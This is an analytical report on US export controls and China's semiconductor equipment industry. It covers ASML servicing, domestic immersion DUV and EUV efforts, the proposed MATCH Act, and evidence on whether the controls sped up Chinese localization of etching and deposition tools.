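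Chinese factories would still have to keep their imported machines working. The laser light source wears out, and a machine gradually loses accuracy unless it is recalibrated. ASML provides maintenance, software updates and spare parts, and analysts usually estimate its service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have been preparing for a cutoff by using outside engineers and gray-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines. They could also strip some machines to repair others. It is hard to say how long these repairs would keep the fleet accurate enough for 7 nm production, because no government has yet cut off service to the whole fleet.

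The factories also need imported materials. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A Chinese-built machine would need the same photoresist.

### What makes a lithography machine useful

Chinese announcements about lithography often emphasize how fine a line a machine can draw, but a factory also needs speed, accurate alignment and reliability. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* examines an announcement from the city government of Hangzhou, which said that a new machine called Xizhi could draw lines 8 nm wide. Xizhi draws point by point with a beam of electrons, which makes it useful for research and for producing masks but far too slow for making chips in volume.

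Throughput is the number of wafers a machine can expose in an hour. Uptime is the share of the time that it is available to work. Together they determine how many finished wafers a group of machines can support each month:

W = N × r × u × 720 / L

N is the number of machines, r is each machine's throughput, u is the uptime, 720 is the number of hours in a month and L is the number of lithography layers per wafer. The table uses Patel, Ahmad and Xie's assumptions of 165 wafers an hour for ASML's machines and 60 layers for a 7 nm chip. The figures for slower machines are invented to show how much performance matters.

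| Performance | 7 nm wafers a month from 5 machines | From 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ASML's (165 an hour, no stops) | 9,900 | 39,600 |
| Half as fast, no stops | 5,000 | 19,800 |
| Half as fast, 60% uptime | 3,000 | 11,900 |

Simpler machines can print the coarser layers, so the real totals could be higher. Each wafer returns to lithography dozens of times, so a breakdown in one machine can also idle the etching and deposition tools around it.

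Overlay is how closely each new pattern lines up with the layers beneath it. ASML's best immersion machines keep the error to about 2.5 nm. SMIC needs this accuracy more than most chipmakers because it uses multipatterning. The lines of its finest wiring are roughly 16 nm wide, with similar gaps between them. Each cut that divides a line into separate wires has to land on that line and miss the next. Independent errors from two exposures typically combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Two errors of 2.5 nm therefore combine to about 3.5 nm, which SMIC can tolerate, while two errors of 8 nm combine to about 11 nm, most of the width of a line.

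Small faults also accumulate across layers. If each of 60 layers ruins 0.1% of the chips, 94% survive, but if each ruins 1%, only 55% do.

### The first domestic immersion machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been China's main lithography company for years. As of May 2025, its most advanced mass-produced machine was a dry DUV model for 90 nm chips. In 2023 it announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, but no factory ever put one to use, and state media soon deleted a report that SMEE had developed it. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay (the alignment error between layers) of 15 nm. That error is small enough for the coarse chips the machine will print, but it is about as wide as a line of SMIC's finest wiring.

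Yuliangsheng, a younger company founded in Shanghai in 2022, got further. It is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, code-named Mount Everest, and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The newspaper compared the machine to the NXT:1950i, which ASML released in 2008. If that comparison is right, a Chinese machine entering production in 2027 would be about 19 years behind ASML's.

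On July 27, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company had begun manufacturing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. ASML's shares fell 8%. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The first machines were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

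Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm, and in theory 5 nm, with multipatterning. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. When the reports came out, no one had shown it in public or disclosed its throughput or overlay.

The reports differ on how far testing had got. The Information said deliveries were planned for later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered the first five machines and that validation had begun. In validation, a chipmaker runs test wafers through the new machine, compares them with wafers from a machine it trusts, and then checks that the results hold up over thousands of wafers. The day after the first report, JP Morgan's analysts said that making a handful of machines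 is very different from making machines fit for high-volume production.

CSIS advises caution about Chinese lithography claims because local governments, universities and companies can gain money and status by exaggerating. That concern applies less here, because Aishengna has no website and has announced nothing, and the news came from unnamed people. The machines probably exist, but that doesn't show that they work well.

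China's 7 nm production needs only dozens of immersion machines in total, so the Chinese effort may become more important than it looked in headlines that compared Aishengna's five machines with the roughly 130 that ASML installs worldwide in a typical year. Estimates of China's current advanced capacity run from under 20,000 wafers a month to 45,000. At this stage, how well the new machines perform matters more than how many there are. Twenty machines as good as ASML's could add almost 40,000 wafers a month, and even twenty slow, unreliable ones could add about 12,000.

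Aishengna imports many critical components from Japan, and delays in getting them have limited its 2026 output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. The target of 20 for 2027 assumes that China will have component makers that do not exist yet. Until then, Aishengna's machines will reduce China's dependence on the Netherlands but not on Japan, which could stop selling the parts.

The controls probably sped up this work. China had made lithography a national priority long before the controls, but SMEE was still stuck at 90 nm. Yuliangsheng dates from 2022 and Aishengna from 2023, when the United States and its allies were tightening their rules. Aishengna was founded one month before the Dutch licensing requirement took effect. Some Chinese industry figures expect the domestic machines to become competitive between 2028 and 2030. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry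 alliance in Beijing, gave that estimate to the state-run Global Times, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

### The EUV prototype

EUV is a much harder problem, because both air and glass absorb the light. An EUV machine therefore has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. In ASML's machines:

1. A nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber.
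2. One laser pulse flattens each droplet. A second, much stronger pulse heats it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light.
3. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it into the rest of the machine.
4. More mirrors shape the beam and send it to the mask, which is itself a mirror with the circuit pattern on it.
5. A last set of mirrors shrinks the image of the pattern and projects it onto the wafer.

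The mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick. Even the best ones absorb about 30% of the light that hits them. After ten reflections, less than 3% of the light is left (0.7^10), so the source has to be extremely bright. The mirrors also have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometer, because any bump distorts the pattern.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarizes the report. Former ASML engineers, working under false names, built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It was finished in early 2025 and produces EUV light, but it had not made working chips when Reuters reported on it. Huawei coordinates the wider program,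 which Tom's Hardware says involves more than 3,000 researchers, and SMEE is responsible for integrating the parts into a complete system.

The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Other reports describe a prototype built around an intercepted light source from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary. If those reports refer to the same machine, its ability to produce light is little evidence that China can make the source itself.

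Chinese research groups have separately reported results from light sources of their own.

| Source | How it makes light | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, in production | Laser pulses | About 600 W |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Electric discharge with help from a laser | About 100 W |
| Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 | Laser pulses | Over 15 W |
| Lin Nan's team | Solid-state laser pulses | Conversion efficiency of 3.42% |

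Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. A commercial machine needs about 5.5%. At 3.42%, the laser would have to deliver about 1.6 times as much energy to produce the same amount of light. That gap is fairly small, and Lin used to lead ASML's work on light-source technology. But a machine in a factory has to sustain that efficiency over tens of thousands of pulses a second, for months at a time.

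The power of an EUV machine's light source largely determines how fast the machine can work. Suppose a machine with a 600 W source spends 10 seconds exposing each wafer and 6 seconds on everything else. It can process 225 wafers an hour. With a 100 W source and the same mirrors, each exposure would take 60 seconds and the machine would process about 55 wafers an hour. With a 15 W source, each exposure would take 400 seconds and the machine would process about 9 wafers an hour.

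Langdao Silex demonstrated a prototype EUV light source in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, 90% of its components are domestic, and the company will need another three to five years to turn it into a commercial product. A weak source that China can build itself may be worth more in the long run than a stronger one assembled from smuggled parts, but the commercial version would arrive in late 2029 at the earliest.

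The mirrors may take longer. ASML gets them from Carl Zeiss, a German company, and Reuters' sources said the prototype trails ASML's machines largely because the Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain comparable optics. A brighter light source would not solve this problem, because poor mirrors blur the pattern however much light reaches them.

Beijing wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. Both dates are for the first chips, and volume production would come later. ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not start mass production with EUV until about 2019. China could be faster, because it knows which approach works, employs people who helped to develop it and can take finished machines apart. But it cannot buy the world's best mirrors and lasers, as ASML could.

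If the first chips arrive in 2030, the EUV restriction will have held completely for 11 years. It has probably also sped up China's work on EUV machines, because China would have had much less reason to develop its own if the Dutch government had allowed the sale. The recruitment drive that brought in the ASML veterans offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and began in 2019, the same year the Dutch government withheld the license.

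### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill to restrict lithography machines and other equipment while China still depends on them. Its full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The Netherlands already restricts exports of some DUV machines, but the bill would go much further. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would:

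- stop sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, including those for older chips, except to existing plants that foreign companies own
- stop sales and servicing of nearly all chipmaking equipment to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC
- give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to adopt matching rules, with one possible extension of up to 90 days
- require the Commerce Department to apply US controls to the exports of any country that has not done so by then

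The bill also covers Chinese toolmakers and applies to foreign goods with any American content. That would probably include some of the Japanese components in Aishengna's machines, so the bill could slow the Chinese substitute as well as cut off the imported machines it is meant to replace.

The bill sets a test for whether China still depends on foreign suppliers for other equipment. A tool counts as a chokepoint unless Chinese makers can meet 75% of Chinese demand with products that a foreign chipmaker would choose as readily as the market leader's. But the bill restricts immersion machines by name, so they would stay restricted even after Chinese ones passed the test.

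As of December 5, 2026, the bill is close to becoming law but has not passed. In July its supporters moved to add it to the annual defense bill, along with two bills on AI chips (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The White House opposed all three in August, according to Semafor. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add the three bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and it plans to vote on this one before its year-end recess.

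Negotiators have weakened the bill's rules on servicing. ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, but the bill no longer requires officials to refuse it. Although this change restricts China less, it may give Washington more leverage, because officials could allow servicing in return for concessions. That leverage will fade as Chinese engineers learn to maintain the machines themselves, and the threat of losing ASML's service gives them a reason to learn quickly.

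ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so. It expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, and JP Morgan estimates that the bill would cut its 2028 revenue by 10%, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

Even so, Dassen is probably right, mainly because of how factories test new tools. A chipmaker that can use ASML machines loses output whenever it spends production time fixing faults in a Chinese one. If it can't get ASML machines, it gives up much less output by doing this, and the Chinese toolmaker gets orders and test results it would otherwise have waited years for. Critics of the bill also warn, according to IO+, that Chinese chipmakers could take apart and copy the ASML machines they already own. Extra government money is less likely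 to make a difference, since Beijing is already redirecting a $47.5 billion chip fund toward lithography and design software.

The bill's supporters argue that China will build its own machines in any case. Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If so, continued sales would bring ASML only a few more years of revenue while giving China more machines to make chips with. Saif Khan, who in 2021 had proposed denying China chipmaking tools while still selling it chips, also supports the bill. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), an announcement from Senator Andy Kim's office, quotes Khan as saying that the bill would close gaps that could weaken the existing controls in the long term.

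The Dutch government objects to the US pressure. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

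The 150-day window would also give Chinese companies time to stockpile, as Huawei did with chips in 2020. They could not stockpile many machines. At 130 a year, ASML would install only about 85 immersion machines worldwide in 240 days, the longest delay the bill allows, and other customers have already ordered many of those. Chinese companies could stockpile spare parts much more easily.

A ban on new machines would do little to China's advanced production at first, because the existing fleet is large enough for the 2027 target. It would matter much more for 2030, when Beijing reportedly wants to be making another 500,000 advanced wafers a month. On Patel, Ahmad and Xie's assumptions, that would take about 250 more DUV machines, almost as many as China is thought to have now. Aishengna could not come close to supplying them at 20 a year, even if each one worked as well as ASML's.

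## Etching and deposition tools: did the controls speed up localization?

SMIC's multipatterning relies on etching and deposition tools as well as lithography machines, and Chinese toolmakers have done far better with etching and deposition than with lithography. Their share of the Chinese market for these tools was small in 2019 and is now a quarter or more. If US controls sped up any part of China's chip industry, these tools are a good place to look for the effect.

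### How much Chinese factories buy at home

The most quoted figure is from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which put the domestic share of chipmaking equipment used in China at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 (TrendForce, *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%*, 2026). The 35% is probably a share of the number of machines, although Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of purchases. The Chinese research firm Ijiwei also puts the domestic share at 35% of machines installed, but at only about 23% of spending, according to 이's South Korean article *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (2026).

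Both figures can be right, because Chinese machines are cheaper. If they made up 35% of the machines and 23% of the spending, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese toolmakers charge less for similar tools and make few of the most expensive kinds.

The 35% is most likely the Chinese share of machines installed during 2025, which is how Wang (2026) seems to use it in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. It is unlikely to be the share of all machines in Chinese factories, because if a fifth of those machines were new that year, three quarters of the new ones would have had to be Chinese to raise the overall share from 25% to 35%.

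Other analysts' estimates are close to the lower figure. The research firm MIR puts the domestic share of spending on wafer-processing tools at 10% in 2021 and 21% in 2025, according to 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). In *China Semicap*, a report for the brokerage Bernstein, Lin and Rasgon (2026) estimate 16% for 2024 and 21% for 2025. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 8% for 2021, 23.2% for 2025 and a projected 39% for 2030.

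The differences are just as large for individual tools. The table adds Chinese companies' share of world sales from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), CSET's update of its earlier study. Ijiwei's figures by tool come from *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs* in Tom's Hardware.

| Tool | Industry association, 2025 | Ijiwei | MIR, share of spending, 2021 to 2025 | Share of world sales, 2025 |
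|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | 50–60% for older chips | 10% to 37% | 10.2%, with cleaning |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 20–30% | | 9.8% |
| Cleaning | | | 23% to 30% | Included with etching |
| Polishing | | | | 12.6% |
| Metrology (measurement and inspection) | 25% | | | |
| Lithography | 18% | Under 5% | | 0.2% |

Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so dividing their share of world sales by China's share of world purchases should give roughly their share of the Chinese market. China bought about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025. Their 10.2% world share in etching and cleaning therefore implies about 28% of the Chinese market, and their 9.8% share in deposition implies about 26%. These estimates are rough because China's share of purchases varies by tool, but they suggest that "over 40%" is too high as a share of spending.

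By the same check, Chinese lithography companies receive less than 1% of Chinese spending. The association's 18% is probably a share of machines rather than spending, or includes packaging tools that CSET puts in another category.

Even on the lower estimates, Chinese toolmakers have grown very quickly. Yole Group estimates that China's equipment market grew from $30.0 billion in 2021 to $46.7 billion in 2025. Applying its localization rates to those totals, domestic toolmakers' sales in China rose from about $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion. If their share had stayed at 8%, they would have sold $3.7 billion in 2025, so about $7 billion of their sales that year came from the higher share. Foreign toolmakers' sales to China also rose, by about 30%.

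Foreign sales may now have peaked. The five largest Japanese toolmakers sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026, their first such fall, according to 芯智讯. The Chinese market was almost flat in 2025, so weak demand does not explain the drop.

### Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier

Naura, a state-backed company founded in 2001, makes etching, deposition and many other tools. It was the world's eighth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2022 and fifth-largest in 2025, according to rankings by the Japanese research firm Global Net in China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Its revenue was 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020 and 27.14 billion yuan ($3.9 billion) in the first nine months of 2025. Some of its revenue comes from equipment for making batteries and solar cells.

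AMEC, based in Shanghai, is best known for etching tools. Its revenue grew 36.6% in 2025, to 12.4 billion yuan. It now has 54 types of equipment, and factories had installed more than 8,800 of its process chambers by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). AMEC also reports that TSMC's supply chain uses its etching tools at nodes down to 3 nm, though TSMC has not publicly confirmed the extent of that use. If AMEC's account is right, it gained some of its experience from a leading foreign customer in an open market.

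SiCarrier has a much shorter record. The Huawei-backed company showed about 30 tools at an industry fair in Shanghai in March 2025, three months after BIS put it on the Entity List. By September it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan in orders and a valuation of 65 billion yuan. It did not attend the 2026 fair (TrendForce, *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China*, 2026).

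Sales figures do not measure what the tools can do, and most Chinese tools still go to factories making older chips. At the end of 2025 Naura had installed etching tools on a 14 nm line and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Chinese companies are much weaker in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for the densest chips. CSET found that they had less than 1% of the world market for atomic layer deposition tools in 2024.

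Industry leaders rate China's chip equipment industry lower than its sales figures might suggest. In a March 2026 article for the journal *Science and Technology Review*, executives from SMIC, YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called the industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Lahiri (2026), *China's Semiconductor Makers Unite In Call To 'Build China's ASML'*. They were also asking for a national effort to build lithography machines, so they had a reason to stress the industry's weakness.

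But their complaint about fragmentation has other support. Wang Zhiyue, who runs the equipment makers' trade association, said that many categories have more than 10 or even 20 companies selling similar products, according to Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*. Insiders told Yicai that US-led restrictions had hastened the industry's growth but also drawn in too many firms. Naura and AMEC have started buying smaller rivals.

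The crowding has led to a price war. Naura's gross margin fell 2.8 percentage points, to 41.4%, in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. In the first half of 2026, nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1%, but most did not improve their gross margins (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Chinese toolmakers have therefore won some of their market share by cutting prices, which leaves them less money for research.

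### How a threat of cutoff can help a toolmaker

Like lithography machines, etching and deposition tools improve mainly through trials in working factories. Qualifying a tool for an advanced production line usually takes 18 to 24 months. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy a proven American tool has little reason to spend time and wafers testing a domestic one, so the domestic tool stays worse and the chipmaker keeps buying the American one.

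Fear of losing foreign supply can break this cycle. A chipmaker gains from testing a domestic tool if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of a cutoff, L is what the chipmaker would lose in a cutoff without a tested substitute, and C is the cost of the trial. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a trial costs $20 million and an unprepared chipmaker would lose $500 million. At a 1% risk of a cutoff, the trial saves an average of $5 million and isn't worth it. At a 10% risk it saves $50 million and is.

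This can happen even when the chipmaker is not under any controls. The best example is YMTC, which makes NAND flash memory (the kind that stores data in phones and computers). In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time, and YMTC formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, as Allen (2024) points out in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS paper that cites Nikkei Asia's reporting on the campaign. But YMTC had seen what happened to ZTE and expected that it might be next.

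The campaign also shows that replacing foreign tools takes years. More than 50% of the equipment at YMTC's third factory in Wuhan is reportedly domestic, and the company is aiming for 70%. But seven years into the campaign, YMTC still needs foreign tools for its advanced memory, according to Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

Other Chinese chipmakers waited longer to turn to domestic suppliers. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and others preferred American equipment and gave domestic firms little chance until the 2023 restrictions, when they "had no choice but to work with domestic suppliers".

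By late 2025, Chinese officials were telling companies that wanted to build or expand a chip factory that at least half their equipment had to be Chinese. China has not published the rule, but three people familiar with it described it to Reuters. Companies have to prove their domestic share with procurement tenders, and officials usually reject applications that fall short. They relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not yet fully available.

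The 50% rule makes it harder to tell what the US controls have done, because it steers chipmakers to domestic suppliers even when they could still legally buy a foreign tool. One of Reuters' sources credited the rule, not the controls, with speeding up Naura's progress in etching. Beijing might never have imposed the rule without the controls, but it had wanted domestic tools for years and could have adopted a similar rule anyway. But the rule came too late to explain most of the increase in domestic tools up to 2025.

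Fear of a cutoff has not persuaded every Chinese chipmaker to switch to domestic tools. In May 2026 SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, and AMEC's chief executive, Gerald Yin, appeared together on state television to urge Chinese chipmakers to test more domestic tools in production. Chang suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the risk. Yin said that Chinese customers still chose foreign tools out of habit. Chinese customers bought $38 billion of chipmaking products from the five largest foreign suppliers in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025).

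Relaxing the controls now would probably not restore chipmakers' old preference for American tools. They would still worry about the next cutoff, and they have already paid for many of the trials. *China Trends #24* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025) reports that Chinese analysts expect China to keep pursuing self-sufficiency even if Washington eases the restrictions.

### Two CSIS analyses

CSIS has published two analyses that reach nearly opposite conclusions about the controls' effect on Chinese toolmakers.

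*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors* (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, 2026) argues that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014. Yet the paper says domestic toolmakers had only 10% to 15% of the Chinese market before the controls tightened, because chipmakers did not want their products. Their share then rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The paper argues that the controls created demand by giving chipmakers a reason to work with domestic toolmakers.

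Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's numbers overstate the jump. Their earlier figure of 10% to 15% resembles estimates of the share of spending, while their 35% appears to be a share of machines. MIR measures spending throughout, and its figures rise from 10% to 21% over four years. That increase is about half as large as theirs, but it still doubled the share.

A before-and-after comparison also attributes every change after 2022 to the controls, even though Beijing gave the industry more money and the worldwide AI boom led Chinese memory makers to expand. More recently, a global shortage of chipmaking tools has pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers, as 이 reported.

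Allen offers four main reasons to doubt that the controls accelerated Chinese toolmaking.

China was already trying to replace foreign tools before the broad controls. A national plan of 2006 called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, the Made in China 2025 program later set targets for domestic equipment, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. This shows that Chinese toolmakers would have grown without the controls, but it does not fully answer Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's argument that the money had achieved little while chipmakers refused to buy the tools.

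Allen also found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had been growing extremely fast since 2015, but that the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, spending should have accelerated. This is good evidence against a sudden change in research effort, but weaker evidence about tool quality, because a toolmaker can learn much more from the same budget once a chipmaker lets it into the factory. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies get bigger, and the data leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries.

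Allen's comparison with other industries shows what can happen without controls. The United States did not restrict exports of the equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla's factory in Shanghai trained local suppliers that now also serve its Chinese competitors. Continued trade can therefore also help a Chinese industry catch up. But solar cells and cars are simpler to make than chip tools, so we can't infer from them how fast Naura would have grown under free trade. Allen uses the comparison to warn against easy conclusions, not to prove that controls would have stopped these industries.

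The most direct objection is that the controls hindered Chinese toolmakers, which until October 2022 could generally buy American components and hire American experts. Foreign suppliers also trained Chinese chipmakers to get the most out of the suppliers' machines, and sometimes did research for them. The US-persons rule and the wider foreign direct product rule cut off much of this help. The controls might therefore have brought Chinese toolmakers more customers while making it harder to build the tools those customers wanted.

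The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Allen accepts that there is "strong evidence" that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want better domestic tools, but he disputes that this was enough to speed up the tools' development. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell say the gains in market share probably came mostly from tools for older chips.

Allen was also writing in 2024, when CSIS's latest figures put the domestic share of purchases at only 9.6%. The share has grown considerably since then, which favors Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's view. But Allen had anticipated one possible reason for this growth, which is that Chinese chipmakers had temporarily reduced their demand for Chinese tools by stockpiling foreign ones before new controls could stop them. Some of the recent growth may be purchases that the stockpiling had delayed.

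### Comparing one tool with another

A 2024 Bernstein analysis that Allen cites found that Chinese firms' progress depended mainly on how complex each part of the industry was, not on how strictly the United States controlled it. Chinese firms have done well in polishing tools, which are relatively simple, and badly in lithography. They did not gain most where the controls were strictest, which is where the largest gains might be expected if the controls had sped up localization.

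Slow progress in strictly controlled tools doesn't necessarily mean that the controls failed to speed up localization. Governments deliberately control the technologies that are hardest to copy, so progress in them would be slow even if the controls helped Chinese firms. Lithography could be advancing faster than it would have without controls and still be far behind. A fairer test would compare tools of similar difficulty that faced different restrictions.

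Etching and cleaning come close to this. American companies dominate etching, while Japanese companies used to dominate cleaning in China, and Japan's controls came nine months after the American rules. Although etching is the harder of the two, Chinese firms gained 27 percentage points of their home market in etching between 2021 and 2025, but only 7 points in cleaning, according to MIR's figures. The larger gain came where buyers had more reason to fear losing American supply, which supports the claim that the controls sped up localization. But the comparison covers only two tools, and Naura and AMEC may simply have been better at making etching tools.

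The evidence from deposition tools, by contrast, suggests that the controls did not speed up localization. CSET found that China gained about 6 percentage points of the world market between 2019 and 2024, roughly what Japan lost, while the American share hardly changed. If fear of American controls had driven the switch, American firms should have lost more. However, world shares can hide American losses in China if those companies gained customers elsewhere.

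*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch et al., 2024) argues that the unusually broad American controls pushed Chinese companies to replace American tools with domestic ones or with tools from other countries. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were growing much more slowly than they would have without this substitution. Allen's figures show that the three largest US toolmakers' revenue still grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, though his 2024 figure was an estimate. China was buying so much equipment that American firms could lose market share there and still sell more.

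South Korea, which has some of the world's largest chipmakers and can buy foreign tools freely, is another rough comparison. Its domestic toolmakers account for around 20% of installed machines, and 이 reports that this share has been stable. China's share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. This suggests that having large chipmakers nearby is not enough to produce such a rapid rise. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's subsidies, because South Korea had no similar threat of cutoff or push for self-sufficiency.

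### What the statistical studies measure

Researchers have used patent and software data to try to measure the response to US restrictions. These studies cover far more cases than a comparison of a few tools, but none of those discussed here measures how well Chinese etching machines work.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) comes closest to testing cause and effect. It compares how patent applications changed after the United States restricted certain fields of technology with how they changed in other fields. Suppose, for illustration, that American applications in China fell by 30% in the restricted fields and by 5% in the others. The estimated effect of the restrictions would be the difference, a fall of 25 percentage points. The study also compares American applicants with those from elsewhere, to remove changes that affected everyone in a restricted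 field.

Patent applications in China by American companies fell by 12% to 40% relative to the unrestricted fields. This suggests that American companies brought less new technology to China, or at least saw less reason to patent it there. Applications in China by Chinese companies and by companies from other countries showed no significant decline, but this is not evidence that Chinese companies innovated faster. The study also suggests that some Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad because losing American customers gave them less reason to innovate.

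The method works only if restricted and unrestricted fields would have developed similarly without the controls. That is doubtful, because the US government restricted the fields it considered most important, and the Chinese government was often subsidizing the same ones.

In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) translated the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million patents filed in China by Chinese inventors, picked out the scientific phrases and looked for the same phrases in earlier research papers. They linked 6.4 million of the patents to 38 million papers, then calculated what share of the phrases appeared in papers from each country.

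| Share of linked phrases in Chinese patents | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Found in papers produced in China | 1% | 26% |
| Found in papers produced in the US | 32% | 17% |
| Phrases up to ten years old that originated in China | 7% | 46% |
| Phrases up to ten years old that originated in the US | 21% | 12% |

In semiconductors, as in some other fields, Chinese patents now share more phrases with Chinese papers than with American ones. But the United States is still the main source of phrases more than ten years old, with 41% against China's 3%. Chinese inventors still build on many American ideas, but those ideas are already public, so export controls can't withdraw them.

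Chen and Esposito describe a trend but do not test its cause. The Chinese share had been rising for two decades and overtook the American share in 2021, before the broad chip controls. A shared phrase also doesn't prove that an inventor read a particular paper. As Chinese scientists publish more, any given phrase becomes more likely to appear in a Chinese paper, even if inventors' reading habits stay the same. A company can also rely entirely on Chinese science and still need an American valve or a Japanese pump for its machine.

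*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how software developers reacted to major US policy events by counting forks, which are copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around those events, weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest around the export controls on computing hardware.

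This fits the idea that restrictions lead people to seek technology they can control themselves. But ChatGPT was released only weeks after the October 2022 rules. It gave developers in both countries a separate reason to take up language models, and Chinese developers may have responded to it differently. Copying free software is also much quicker and cheaper than qualifying a new machine in a chip factory, so the result is weak evidence about toolmakers.

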